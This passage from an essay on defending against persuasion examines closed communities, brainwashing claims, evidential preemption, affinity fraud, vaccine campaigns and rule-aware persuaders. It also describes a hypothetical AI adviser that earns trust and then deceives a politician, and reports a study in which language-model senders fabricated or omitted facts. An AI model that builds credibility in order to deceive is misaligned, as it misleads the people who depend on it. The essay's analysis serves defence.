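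Isolation would also remove a source of correction. Christiano notes that a community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses out to others, but might never recover if AI systems protected it from the consequences. Dai suspects that competition is the main reason good habits of reasoning spread at all. He guesses that bad deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano guesses about 20%. Christiano thinks much of that 20% loss would come from people locking in a mistaken view, and he is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

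## Closed communities as protection and as a route for persuasion

Some communities have lived with a modest version of this separation for generations. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who mostly do without cars and the internet, limit outside influence in their homes. So do many Haredi Jews, members of the most strictly observant branches of Orthodox Judaism. Members of these communities don't have to judge every message for themselves or keep a resolution alone, because their neighbors follow the same rules and notice when someone doesn't.

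Insular communities like these limit contact with outsiders. A high-control group also polices what its members think and makes it hard for them to leave. An Amish carpenter may work for non-Amish customers all week and keep his doubts about the bishop to himself. This was harder in the Unification Church, a new religion whose members became known as Moonies. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) describes living in its centers while she studied it. Members saw outsiders as satanic and might feel bound to report one another's doubts to the leaders, so they had almost nobody to discuss a doubt with. But the line between the two kinds of group isn't sharp, since the Amish shun baptized members who leave.

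### Not hearing outsiders and not trusting them

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside opinion. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, often by accident. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust everyone outside, and to belong, they must share beliefs that support that distrust. Someone in a bubble may therefore change her mind as soon as she meets the missing evidence, while someone in an echo chamber may have already heard it many times from people she distrusts.

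An outbreak in Ohio in 2014 looked more like a bubble. Amish travelers brought measles home from the Philippines, and 383 people caught it, nearly all of them Amish. Many families had never seen much need for the vaccine. When health officials offered it free, more than 10,000 people in the area accepted. (Having measles next door was probably persuasive too.)

Nguyen's example of an echo chamber is an online forum devoted to Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizzeria. One member went to the pizzeria with a rifle to free the children, found none, and gave himself up. Other members decided that he was an actor hired by the conspirators, and took the episode as further proof of the conspiracy's power.

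Distrusting most outsiders can be reasonable. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to think that most people around him were corrupt and hostile to the truth. Members of an echo chamber go wrong by distrusting people for being outsiders, regardless of their record, but the two situations can look alike from inside.

### How a community keeps persuasion out

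Amish church districts, usually of 20 to 40 households each, set their own rules. Members meet before communion in spring and fall to reaffirm the rules and discuss changes, and a district may postpone communion if members disagree seriously. When a new device appears, they ask how it would affect family and church life. In the early twentieth century, the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against telephones in the home. They later accepted shared telephones in small outdoor sheds, which let a farmer call the vet but keep calls from interrupting dinner.

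This arrangement has two advantages over a private limit on contact. A district can decide about a device before most members have grown attached to it. A shared rule also makes a device easier to refuse. A teenager who gives up her smartphone loses much of her social life if all her friends have one, but little if none of them do. However, the district considers only how a device will affect the community, not whether the things people would learn from it are true.

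Haredi rabbis in Israel set up a committee in the 2000s that arranged for phone companies to sell "kosher" phones, which make calls but have no internet access or texting. The numbers have recognizable prefixes, so a school can tell from a parent's number whether the family is following the rule. Haredim who need the internet for work can use a filtering service that blocks most of it.

The committee could also block individual phone numbers, and critics complained that it had blocked helplines for victims of abuse. Whoever keeps such a list can use it to block pornography, but also to block anyone members might complain to about the community. Like Ulysses, who trusted Circe's advice about the Sirens, parents who accept the filter to protect their children are trusting the people who run it.

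### What retention figures measure

At least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, which puts the population at 421,200. Researchers at Penn State give about the same rate and found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. The Amish therefore grow almost entirely by having large families and keeping their children in the church.

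A retention rate can't show on its own why people stay. If 85 of 100 young people join, perhaps all 85 want to, or perhaps 30 of them would leave if they had a high school diploma and somewhere to live. Amish schooling normally ends after eighth grade, most of a young person's friends and relatives are Amish, and the first language at home is usually a German dialect.

Shunning probably explains less of the 85% than outsiders suppose. The Amish baptize people who are old enough to choose, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and shun only those who leave after baptism. Someone who declines to join can still eat at her parents' table. (Some members do leave after baptism, as Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* notes, so the share who stay for life is a little lower than the share who join.)

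A better test is what happens when leaving gets easier. Over the past few decades, many Amish men have moved from farming into construction and factory work, which gives them skills and contacts they could use outside. If the difficulty of leaving were the main thing keeping people in, more should have left. Penn State's researchers think even fewer have left in recent years. This suggests that attachment to the life matters a great deal. But the Amish also replaced public schools with their own over roughly the same period, so young people now know less about the alternatives.

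Making it hard to leave doesn't guarantee that members stay, either. Jehovah's Witnesses shun baptized members who leave, but the Pew Research Center found in 2014 that only 34% of Americans raised as Witnesses still belonged. Barker found that a large majority of the first members' children who grew up in the Unification Church had left it.

### The dispute over brainwashing

The idea that a group can take over a person's mind became popular in the 1950s, after reports of how Chinese Communists treated their prisoners. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform". His *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) lists eight features of the environments that practice it. The most basic is milieu control, or controlling everything people see, hear, read and say, and as far as possible what they say to themselves.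 Others include compulsory confession and the "thought-terminating cliché", a stock phrase that ends discussion. In China, for example, anyone who wanted to weigh an alternative idea could be dismissed as having a "bourgeois mentality".

According to Lifton, milieu control "never succeeds in becoming absolute", because outside information gets in. He adds that constant confession is meant to abolish secrets, but people learn to confess small things to hide larger ones, which often include doubts about the movement. Many end up publicly professing beliefs they don't hold.

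Barnabas Ministry, a Christian website, quotes his verdict that the prison program failed to win Westerners over to communism. He counted only one lasting convert among the 25, although their captors had complete physical control over them. We can infer little from this about how they thought while they were in prison, but it suggests that most of the effect depended on staying there.

In the 1970s, many parents came to believe that the Unification Church had brainwashed their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap them and hold them until they gave up the religion. Barker tested this belief by following more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them didn't join. Most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years, leaving fewer than 4% of the original group as members.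 An American psychologist got very similar results in a similar study at around the same time.

Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that their effects could be reversed. Some listeners found this hard to accept, and when she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, indignant callers insisted that there were hundreds or thousands. She also found that people who had been kidnapped often went back more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents. If a movement has told its members that outsiders are dangerous, being locked up by outsiders makes that warning more credible.

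Defenders of the brainwashing idea reply that nobody serious thought it worked on everyone. They find it remarkable that a short workshop could turn even 4% of its attendees into long-term members of such a demanding movement. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but attendees had already shown some interest by agreeing to come, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have joined a movement like this anyway.

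A better reply is that Barker measured recruitment, whereas control may matter most later. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2020) cites the sociologist Janja Lalich, a former member of a political cult, who holds that groups don't typically use brainwashing during recruitment. She thinks committed members still make choices, but within a very narrow range. Barker later interviewed a woman convicted of terrorism who had been groomed as a suicide bomber. She judged that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree", and thought something similar might happen to some members of closed communities.

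Critics doubt that the word "brainwashing" explains anything. Richardson argues in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that the explanation suits nearly everyone involved, because it blames the religion rather than the convert, the parents or the wider society. Others object that the theory says converts lose their free will, a loss that no experiment could detect. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who defended the concept, denied that it had anything to do with free will. Kent and Lindquist add that scholars often don't say whether they mean a program that a group runs or the state of mind the program is meant to produce. A group can run the program without producing that state of mind.

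Two leading critics of the idea in this dispute belonged to an alternative religious movement, and two leading defenders had been in political cults. Kent has himself argued for the concept in print. Barker's figures are more useful than most of the argument because anyone can see how she got them. They rule out the strongest claims about recruitment, but not the possibility of a powerful hold on the few who stay.

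### Warning members what critics will say

A group doesn't need complete control if its members discount outside criticism on their own. In *Evidential Preemption*, the philosopher Endre Begby (2021) describes a technique that can lead them to do this. A speaker makes a claim and warns that others will offer evidence against it, implying that the evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. A leader might say, "Doctors will tell you that our remedy is useless, because it threatens their income."

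Suppose a member is 80% sure that the remedy works, so her odds are 4:1. If nobody had warned her, she would expect a doctor to call it useless 90% of the time if it was and 30% of the time if it worked. The effect of the warning then goes like this:

1. Without the warning, hearing a doctor condemn the remedy has a likelihood ratio of 3 against it. Her odds fall to 4:3, and her confidence to 57%.
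2. If she believes the warning, she expects doctors to condemn the remedy 90% of the time whether or not it works. The ratio is then 1, and she stays at 80%.
3. She may also give the leader credit for predicting what the doctor said. If she thinks that his prediction was 90% likely to come true if he was right about the remedy and only 60% likely if he was wrong, the ratio is 1.5 in his favor. Her odds rise to 6:1, and her confidence to 86%.

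The same doctor's opinion can therefore lower her confidence by 23 points or raise it by 6. Nguyen is referring to the third step when he says that criticism can strengthen an echo chamber, and he thinks every plausible real example includes a similar step.

But the third step is mistaken. Doctors nearly always condemn useless remedies, so the prediction was at least as likely to come true if the leader was wrong as if he was right. He therefore deserves no credit for it. He would deserve some if he had predicted something surprising, such as a particular doctor privately admitting to using the remedy.

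The second step is harder to assess. Begby holds that someone who reasonably trusts a speaker's claim should normally also trust his judgment of the evidence for it. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning itself is a reason to trust the speaker less. If a stranger tells you that it's 2 p.m. but that other people may say it's 4, you should trust her less than if she had just told you the time. On this view, the member learns that doctors reject the remedy as soon as the leader says so. Unless she has some other reason to think the doctors are dishonest, her confidence should drop to 57% at that point. It can stay there when the doctor speaks, because she has already allowed for his opinion.

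Butzer also discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly in which two equally good experts each warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which one the listener meets first. It would be absurd for her to believe whichever expert spoke first. Begby agrees, but thinks that a warning has force when a listener has good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the critic. Butzer replies that the earlier trust explains this, because the listener would have favored the speaker over an unknown critic even without a warning.

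That seems right, and it explains why the technique suits closed communities. A stranger who tried it would mostly raise suspicion, but it can be very effective coming from a leader whom a woman has trusted since childhood and whom everyone she knows trusts. The same trust also makes honest warnings possible. A pediatrician may tell new parents that they will read frightening stories about vaccines online and explain what is wrong with those stories. Begby accepts that such warnings can help people who couldn't sort through the evidence alone. The parents can test the pediatrician's explanation, whereas the leader's remark about doctors' income would apply equally well to any remedy.

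### When the persuader is already inside

People in a close community hear the same opinion from many people they trust, and can easily mistake each repetition for new evidence. Suppose a man thinks an investment has a 10% chance of being sound, and that each of his neighbors is twice as likely to approve of a sound investment as an unsound one. If ten neighbors looked into it independently and approved, he should raise his estimate to 99%. If all ten are repeating what one elder told them, he should raise it only to 18%. Nguyen compares the mistake to buying several copies of a newspaper to check that its story is true.

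When a community discounts what outsiders say but believes insiders, an outsider will struggle to persuade anyone, but a view that one member adopts can spread easily to the rest. Suppose a persuader approaches each of the 1,000 adults in an open town and wins over 2% of them, or 20 people. In a closed community of the same size, his chance with any one person is only 0.2%, but everyone will follow if he wins over any one of five elders. If he approaches only the elders, he has about a 1% chance of winning over the whole community, for an average of 10 people, half as many as in the town. But if he spends months studying the elders and raises his chance with each to 10%, he has a 41% chance of winning over everyone, for an average of 410.

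Real communities are less obedient than this, and the other four elders would probably object. But the example shows how closure can stop most persuaders while making the few who get through much more dangerous. Closure also gives persuaders a reason to concentrate on a handful of people.

In affinity fraud, a swindler targets a group whose members trust one another, often by belonging to it or by winning over a respected member. Monroe Beachy, an Amish man in Sugarcreek, Ohio, ran an investment business for more than twenty years. He took in at least $33 million from more than 2,600 people, most of them Amish, and told them he was buying safe government securities. He had actually made riskier investments and hidden the losses. By the time the business went bankrupt in 2010, about half the money was gone.

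Limits on contact with outsiders did not protect Beachy's investors, because he wasn't an outsider. The limits may even have helped him, since people who rarely deal with banks have less to compare an offer with. Some of the Amish later asked the bankruptcy court to let the community settle the matter itself, but the judge refused.

The respected member who spreads a fraud may also be one of its victims. He believes in the investment, has put his own savings into it, and will suffer if it fails. Mercier says people ask whether a speaker means well and has something to lose. This member passes both tests, even though he doesn't understand the investment.

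### Vaccine campaigns

Anti-vaccination campaigners have used the same route. From the fall of 2018 to the summer of 2019, New York City recorded 649 cases of measles, about 93% of them in the Orthodox Jewish community. Twenty patients needed intensive care. Most Orthodox families vaccinate their children, and prominent rabbis urged them to. But a group of Orthodox parents had distributed a glossy handbook that combined false claims about vaccines with religious arguments, and telephone hotlines carried similar talks to mothers who didn't use the internet.

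Blocking internet access on phones did not stop the campaigners, because they could still reach people through a telephone hotline, which the community trusted. Outsiders could also take part once insiders let them in. In May 2019, Andrew Wakefield, the former British doctor whose discredited research linked the measles vaccine to autism, spoke by video to hundreds of people at a meeting in an Orthodox area north of the city.

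Orthodox nurses used the same networks to respond. They wrote their own booklet and met with mothers in small groups to go through the handbook's claims one at a time. The nurses were harder to dismiss as outsiders than a city official making the same points would have been.

The number of measles cases doesn't measure how many people the campaign persuaded, because measles spreads fast in large families and crowded schools, and a small unvaccinated minority can cause a big outbreak. Vaccination rates in Minnesota come closer to measuring persuasion. Among two-year-olds in the state's Somali community, measles vaccination fell from 92% in 2004 to 42% in 2014, as parents came to fear that the vaccine caused autism. An outbreak in 2017 infected 75 people, most of them Somali American. Campaigners had held meetings for Somali parents, and Wakefield had visited more than once, but the decline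 had begun before he came. He and the other campaigners seem to have reinforced a fear that was already spreading between families.

A measles outbreak that began in Texas in early 2025 was centered on a Mennonite community in Gaines County. The state had counted 762 cases by the time it declared the outbreak over in August. Ninety-nine people had been hospitalized, and two unvaccinated children had died. Children's Health Defense, which campaigns against vaccines, published an interview in which the parents of the first child to die said they still wouldn't recommend the vaccine. For other Mennonites, this was testimony from people like themselves who had lost a child.

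The interview came after the outbreak, so it can't have caused it. Nearly 18% of the county's kindergartners already had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, and many Mennonite children didn't attend public schools. But the campaigners may have kept the deaths from changing people's minds. Among the Amish of Ohio, measles nearby seems to have changed minds.

### Children raised behind AI filters

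Closed communities have so far had to work hard to stay closed. Parents who want to shield their children must vet books and friends, find other families who agree with them, and accept that the children may earn less as adults. People who study the long-term effects of AI have debated what would happen if these burdens disappeared. In one scenario, a Christian homeschooling group still meets weekly in the year 3000 and teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

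The scenario assumes that several larger dangers are avoided, so AI systems do what people ask, power stays widely spread, and everyone has enough to live on. Outside the community, AI produces entertainment and propaganda so compelling that parents are right to fear it. Inside, AI writes thousands of good novels that fit the parents' beliefs, teaches advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and reads every message a child receives. A child who starts to doubt gets a well-judged, well-timed talk. Since nobody needs a job, a sheltered education doesn't hurt a child's ability to make a living. If medicine also stops people from aging, the same elders could stay in charge indefinitely.

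Optimists answer that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence, so with enough time and help these families would change their minds. Pessimists doubt that most people put following the evidence above their other principles. If an AI system told a devout man that his faith was unfounded, he could switch to a different AI system. Some optimists hope that philosophers will eventually find a way of judging arguments that nearly everyone can accept, but many people might reject a method that threatened their religion.

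The history of high-control groups gives some reason to doubt that the filters would work so well. The prisoners Lifton studied had secret doubts under constant surveillance, and most of the children who grew up in the Unification Church left it. But members of those groups still met outsiders, and tired officials couldn't watch everybody. An AI system that monitored people continuously could close many of these gaps, though children might also learn to hide their doubts better.

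The strongest moral objection is that a parent who asks an AI system to protect her daughter's faith is binding her daughter, not just herself. The US Supreme Court faced an early version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children involved had told the court what she wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents shouldn't close off choices their child will be entitled to make as an adult.

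Parents can reply that every upbringing closes off some choices, and that a child raised without religion has also had her beliefs shaped by someone. They can add that in this scenario the outside world is full of systems designed to capture her. A law that forced every child to face those systems unprotected would let the most persuasive one capture her. If the government instead chose what children had to hear, it would gain a great deal of power over what the next generation believed.

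A narrower rule would leave parents free to teach what they like but protect the child's ability to leave. She would need enough education to live elsewhere, the knowledge that other people live differently, and someone outside the community to talk to in private. The Amish offer part of this, since their young people see something of the outside world and decide about baptism when they are nearly grown. A system that read all her messages would take away the private conversation, and she might have to choose without ever having spoken to anyone who had chosen differently.

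## Persuaders who know the defender's rule

A man turned up at a Tel Aviv bar that was full. The hostess explained that she could now admit only people who were meeting a friend inside, so he told her his friend was inside. He said afterwards that he wouldn't have known which lie to tell if she hadn't explained the rule.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) use his story in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* to introduce a general problem. A defender who announces what would persuade her also tells a dishonest persuader what to say. The hostess couldn't check whether anyone had a friend inside, so among people who knew her rule, it kept out only the honest ones.

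### Alice, Bob and Carol

Suppose a hiring committee wants people whose preferences are consistent. It describes three plans, A, B and C, and asks each candidate to choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is going around in a circle, and the committee wants to turn that person down. All the candidates will lie to get the job, and nobody can check what they really prefer. The committee announces four rules:

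1. If you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C.
2. If you prefer C to B and B to A, you must prefer C to A.
3. If you prefer A to both of the others, you must prefer C to B.
4. If you prefer C to both of the others, you must prefer A to B.

The first two rules require consistency. The last two are unrelated to consistency and exclude anyone who ranks B in the middle.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that candidates lie in a simple way. A candidate first checks whether his true answers would pass. If not, he finds a rule they break, changes his answers to fit that rule, and checks the new answers against all four rules. If no rule leads him to answers that pass, he gives up.

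| Candidate | True preferences | Answers after following the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A over C over B | The truth | Passes |
| Bob | A over B over C | A over C over B (from rule 3) | Passes |
| Carol | A over B, B over C, C over A | A over B over C (from rule 1) | Fails, because this breaks rule 3 |

The committee gets what it wanted, since Alice and Bob are consistent and Carol isn't. Without the two odd rules, Carol's first lie would have passed.

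But Carol fails only because she gives up so soon. Four of the eight possible sets of answers pass, so she could find one in a minute with pencil and paper. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a fully rational candidate can pass whatever the truth is. The same is true of any published test that has a passing set of answers, if nobody can check whether a candidate's answers are true. Glazer and Rubinstein's model covers people who have little time and no expert advice.

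An online experiment tested the idea with people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants answered three questions, such as whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake. They then imagined a lottery open only to people whose answers satisfied six rules, where no one could check the answers. Two of the eight possible sets of answers passed. Among people whose original answers passed, 80% gave passing answers when answering for the lottery. The figure was 54% among those whom a rule pointed toward a passing set, and 36% among everyone else.

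In this design, the lottery should admit the first two groups, and 63% of their combined members passed. Passing had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so it was weak evidence that someone should be admitted. That ratio came from people working alone for a few minutes. Anyone who can give the six rules to a chatbot has the expert advice that the model leaves out, and the ratio then falls to 1.

If the hostess had kept her rule secret, visitors who really had friends inside might not have thought to mention them, and the secret would have lasted only until someone got in and told other people how.

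### Arguing from the defender's own values

Someone who fixes their values in advance can still be persuaded about what those values require. A persuader can present a request as an application of them, which psychologists call moral reframing. In experiments with Americans, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection when the case for it was about purity and contamination, and that liberals became more supportive of military spending when the argument was about the armed forces giving poor people a fair chance.

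The woman who gave up meat at twenty asked her partner to treat any change of heart as backsliding. Suppose a rancher tells her that growing crops kills more field mice than grazing cattle does, so someone who cares about animals should eat his beef. He is appealing to values she already holds, so her arrangement doesn't cover him. A promise never to eat beef would have stopped him, because it forbids a specific act and nobody has to judge whether her values have changed. But if he is right about the mice, keeping that promise would make her do more harm by her own standards.

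Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a similar negotiating tactic, which he calls casuistry. Suppose a union's leaders have sworn to accept only a raise that matches productivity. The employer can point out that "productivity" has several meanings. If the members can no longer tell whether an offer honors the pledge, the pledge puts much less pressure on the leaders to refuse the offer.

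### Selecting true facts

A defender who insists on true, checkable evidence may still hear only the truths that suit the persuader, as with the clever arguer and his box. But she can sometimes write a rule that works even if the persuader knows it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) analyze a problem of this kind in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*.

Suppose a builder has finished five jobs, each as likely to have gone well as badly. A homeowner wants to hire him if at least three went well, but she has time to look at only two, and he chooses which. If she hires him after seeing any two good jobs, she is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, or 31% of the time. If she insists on two good jobs that he did one after the other, she is wrong in 5 cases, or 16%.

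Builders with three good jobs can show two in a row nine times out of ten, compared with four times out of ten for builders with only two. Knowing this rule doesn't help a builder, because he can't turn a bad job into a good one, whereas anyone could get around the hostess's rule by inventing a friend.

### Earning trust and spending it

People who can't check a claim often judge it by the speaker's record, and a persuader who knows this can build a good one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by being reliably useful, and in some situations he then benefits from exploiting that trust.

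Suppose half of all financial advisers are honest and the other half are waiting for a chance to cheat a client on a large investment. Both kinds give good advice about $1,000 decisions, because the dishonest ones don't want to spoil that chance. Ten good tips are then equally likely from either kind, so a client about to invest $100,000 on the eleventh should still think there is a 50% chance that the adviser is dishonest.

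*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a fictional politician who ignores an AI adviser's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state ends up paying $40 million for emergency repairs, and she learns to listen to the AI. Later it tells her, falsely, that her longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. It uses the same helpful tone as it did for its good advice, and she has no particular reason to single this claim out for checking. The example assumes an AI that is trying to deceive her, but it shows why the AI's good record on other questions wouldn't protect her.

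A client can limit the damage by never risking more on one tip than the earlier tips have earned him. If he has made $3,000 by following the adviser and stakes at most $3,000 on the next tip, a single betrayal can at most wipe out those gains. But he then can't rely on the adviser for the large decisions where good advice would help most.

He could also raise the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies the reverse problem, in which the listener may be hiding a bias from the adviser. If the possible conflict between them is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and lets them grow. This gives a biased listener a reason to behave well for now, because more important decisions are still to come, rather than exposing her at the start.

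Some advisers can cheat repeatedly without anyone finding out. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is imperfect, so that a lie can pass for an honest mistake. Suppose an honest stock tipster is right 80% of the time. One who reverses a tenth of his tips would be right 74% of the time. It would take nearly 300 tips, on average, before his record was 20 times as likely to have come from a tipster who cheats this way as from an honest one.

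Online ratings have a related weakness, because they don't count the lies that buyers miss. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of refurbished phones whose public score rises whenever he admits that a phone is bad, and falls only when a buyer catches him lying. If he lies about half of his bad phones and buyers catch a quarter of the lies, his score settles at 80% instead of 50%. Buyers who know the detection rate can calculate the true figure from his score, so he gains nothing by managing it with them.

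A listener might threaten never to believe a liar again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines this threat when the speaker is the only expert. After he lies, the listener still needs his advice and he still wants her attention, so both would rather reconcile. If he foresees this, the threat deters him much less.

### Small steps and people who can release the defender

A caller who knows that the bookkeeper needs a second signature above $10,000 can ask her for twenty transfers of $9,900 and get $198,000 on her signature alone. Schelling notes that this tactic works whenever a persuader can divide what he wants into small parts but the defender's response comes only "in the large economy size".

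His remedy is to respond to each step. To stop a man from kicking a dog, he suggests threatening the man with a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it. The firm could do something similar by applying its limit to the total a payee receives in a month. The caller could then use twenty payees, so the firm might also need a limit on payments to new payees.

A persuader can also go to whoever has the power to release the defender. Schelling imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he pays more, he loses $5,000. The seller now seems to have no choice but to accept $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, because otherwise the seller will settle for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing.

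A buyer who lets someone else hold him to his commitment has moved the negotiation to that person, which helps him only if that person is harder to reach or persuade. A salesman who knows that a car buyer's wife holds his bank card will invite them both to the showroom. A buyer who binds himself with a bet could instead make many small bets with different people, so that the seller would have to find them all.

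### Making the defender stop listening

Sometimes a persuader gains most when the defender ignores everyone. Suppose a river town gets one genuine flood warning a year, and a saboteur adds nineteen false ones. Each warning is then 5% likely to be true. If leaving home is more than a twentieth as bad for a family as being there during a flood, they do best to stay put every time, even though they will be at home when the flood comes. The saboteur has made them ignore the real warning without persuading them of anything false.

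In May 1973 Israel went on alert for an Egyptian attack that never came. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later claimed that he had staged the scare as part of his war plan. When Egyptian troops massed again that October, Israeli intelligence mistook the buildup for an exercise, and the attack surprised Israel.

A strict rule about closing off sources makes this tactic easier. If a defender is known to drop any source that once misleads her, an enemy can cut her off from a good newspaper by getting it to publish one convincing fake story. The leader in Begby's account of evidential preemption gets a similar result by warning his followers about doctors in advance. If a second, honest AI accused the politician's AI of lying, the politician might end up distrusting both, and the dishonest AI would have silenced its critic without having to refute the accusation.

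The best protection is to check a warning rather than simply obey or ignore it. The town could install a river gauge that families can read from home. They could then take the twentieth warning as seriously as the first with very little effort.

### Defenders who gain from being visibly out of reach

The regulator gained from announcing a high standard of proof, because the lobbyists then brought better evidence. Schelling describes defenders who gain because the persuader gives up. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock. A robber who reads it has no reason to threaten the driver, because the driver can't open the truck. Time locks on bank vaults protect bank staff in the same way. A compulsory secret ballot protects voters, because nobody can tell whether a voter has obeyed a threat.

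Being impossible to contact can also be a defense. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't communicate with the victim's family. Schelling suggests, not very seriously, that a law confining the friends and relatives of every victim might make kidnapping unprofitable.

The defense works only if the persuader learns of the obstacle before he commits himself. As Schelling puts it, being out of town does no good once the messenger arrives with a threat the other side is already bound to carry out. If the robber doesn't believe the sign saying the driver has no key, the driver is worse off than if he had one.

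These examples all involve pressure, and the defender loses nothing useful by not hearing a threat. But arguments can contain useful information, so a regulator whom nothing can persuade also loses the benefit of the lobbyists' useful studies.

### Treating silence as bad news

A defender can also gain by letting everyone know that she assumes the worst about whatever a persuader leaves out. The economist Paul Milgrom analyzed this in 1981 for sellers who can hide information but can't lie about it.

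Suppose an inspector has scored every used car from 1 to 10, with all scores equally common, and an owner can show the certificate or keep it hidden. The argument then proceeds in steps:

1. If buyers assume that a car without a certificate is average, at 5.5, every owner with a 6 or better shows the certificate.
2. The hidden scores now run from 1 to 5 and average 3, so owners with a 4 or a 5 show theirs.
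3. The rest average 2, so owners with a 3 do the same.
4. Only 1s and 2s remain, averaging 1.5, so owners with a 2 show theirs too.

Buyers can then safely treat silence as a 1. Economists call this process unraveling. The owners reveal their scores because they know buyers are suspicious of silence.

This reasoning depends on buyers knowing that every owner has a certificate. Suppose half of the owners never had an inspection. Their cars average 5.5, and owners with bad scores can pretend to be among them. Owners with a 5 or better then show their certificates and the rest stay silent, so a silent owner's car is worth about 4.6 on average. A buyer who still treated silence as a 1 would turn down many decent cars.

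*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models as senders and receivers in games about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. In one comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast tried to influence GPT-5 mini. When the receiver couldn't check anything, the sender fabricated and exaggerated freely. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating but began leaving out whatever was unfavorable. The receiver's judgments were still the most accurate under these conditions.

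Omission can benefit a sender because receivers aren't always suspicious enough. In the larger version of the main game, at least three of the five models, when acting as receivers, treated the facts a sender left out as about average, which is the first step of the used-car argument, before the unraveling starts. Some generosity was reasonable because each claim reduced the sender's payoff, so a sender could have left out a fact to avoid that loss rather than to hide something bad.

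### Random checks

A defender can announce that she will check claims at random. Suppose a persuader makes twenty claims and she draws three by lot to check. She has a 15% chance of catching him if he lies once, and a 60% chance of catching at least one lie if he lies five times. Random checks therefore need a serious penalty to deter a single lie. In this example, the penalty must be more than about six times what he would gain from the lie.

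In the problem of the builder and his five jobs, the homeowner should choose at random what to check, because this makes it risky for the builder to lie. But Glazer and Rubinstein prove that she gains nothing by tossing a coin over whether to accept his evidence, since the coin toss doesn't give him any reason to tell the truth.

Randomness can also protect the people who hold the power of release. Schelling notes that employers who assign watchmen in random pairs make them harder to bribe and also protect them from threats. A criminal who doesn't know who will be on duty can't bribe or threaten the right person in advance. The regulator had a similar advantage because her lawyers' opinion arrived only after the lobbyists had ordered their study.

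### Staying secure when the persuader knows the system

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how their systems work. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its full description. Only the key has to stay secret, and it should be easy to change. Relying on a secret method is worse, because a single leak compromises everyone who uses it.

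Some defenses against persuasion work even when the persuader knows everything about them. If a mathematician checks proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, knowing this doesn't help anyone pass off false ones. Random checks also work when the persuader knows the rule, but what will be checked has to stay secret. An announced standard of proof works too, as long as the persuader can't fake or hide results.

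Deference to experts does worse, because a persuader who knows that someone trusts any widely supported view can manufacture the support. The politician, for instance, finds six other sources that agree with the AI, but all six trace back to it. If the members of a closed community follow five elders, their defense fails as soon as a persuader learns who the elders are.

A private resolution not to be moved is also vulnerable because a persuader can learn the defender's reactions. After talking to her for months, he may be able to predict which approach will overcome her resolve, and he could rehearse it on similar people. She can't fix this by trying to be unpredictable, because people are bad at behaving randomly, so she has to let a coin or a computer choose for her.

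A commitment can therefore still work against a persuader who knows about it if its terms are harder to meet with a false claim than with a true one. It should count small steps together, and nobody the persuader can reach should be able to waive it. If the defender can check only part of what the persuader tells her, he must not be able to predict which part she will check.

The bookkeeper's firm could meet most of these conditions and print its rule on its website. No new payee could receive more than $10,000 in total until an employee had phoned the supplier on a number from an independent directory. A computer would pick the employee from a group of ten on the day, and even the chief executive would need a week to change the rule. A fraudster who read this would learn that he couldn't avoid the limit by splitting the payment, work on the right employee in advance or rush the chief executive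 into changing the rule. He could still succeed by taking over the supplier's phone line. He could also send so many urgent requests that the staff asked the firm to drop the rule, so the call has to be quick enough that staff will keep making it.

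## Measuring whether a defense blocks falsehoods or blocks everything

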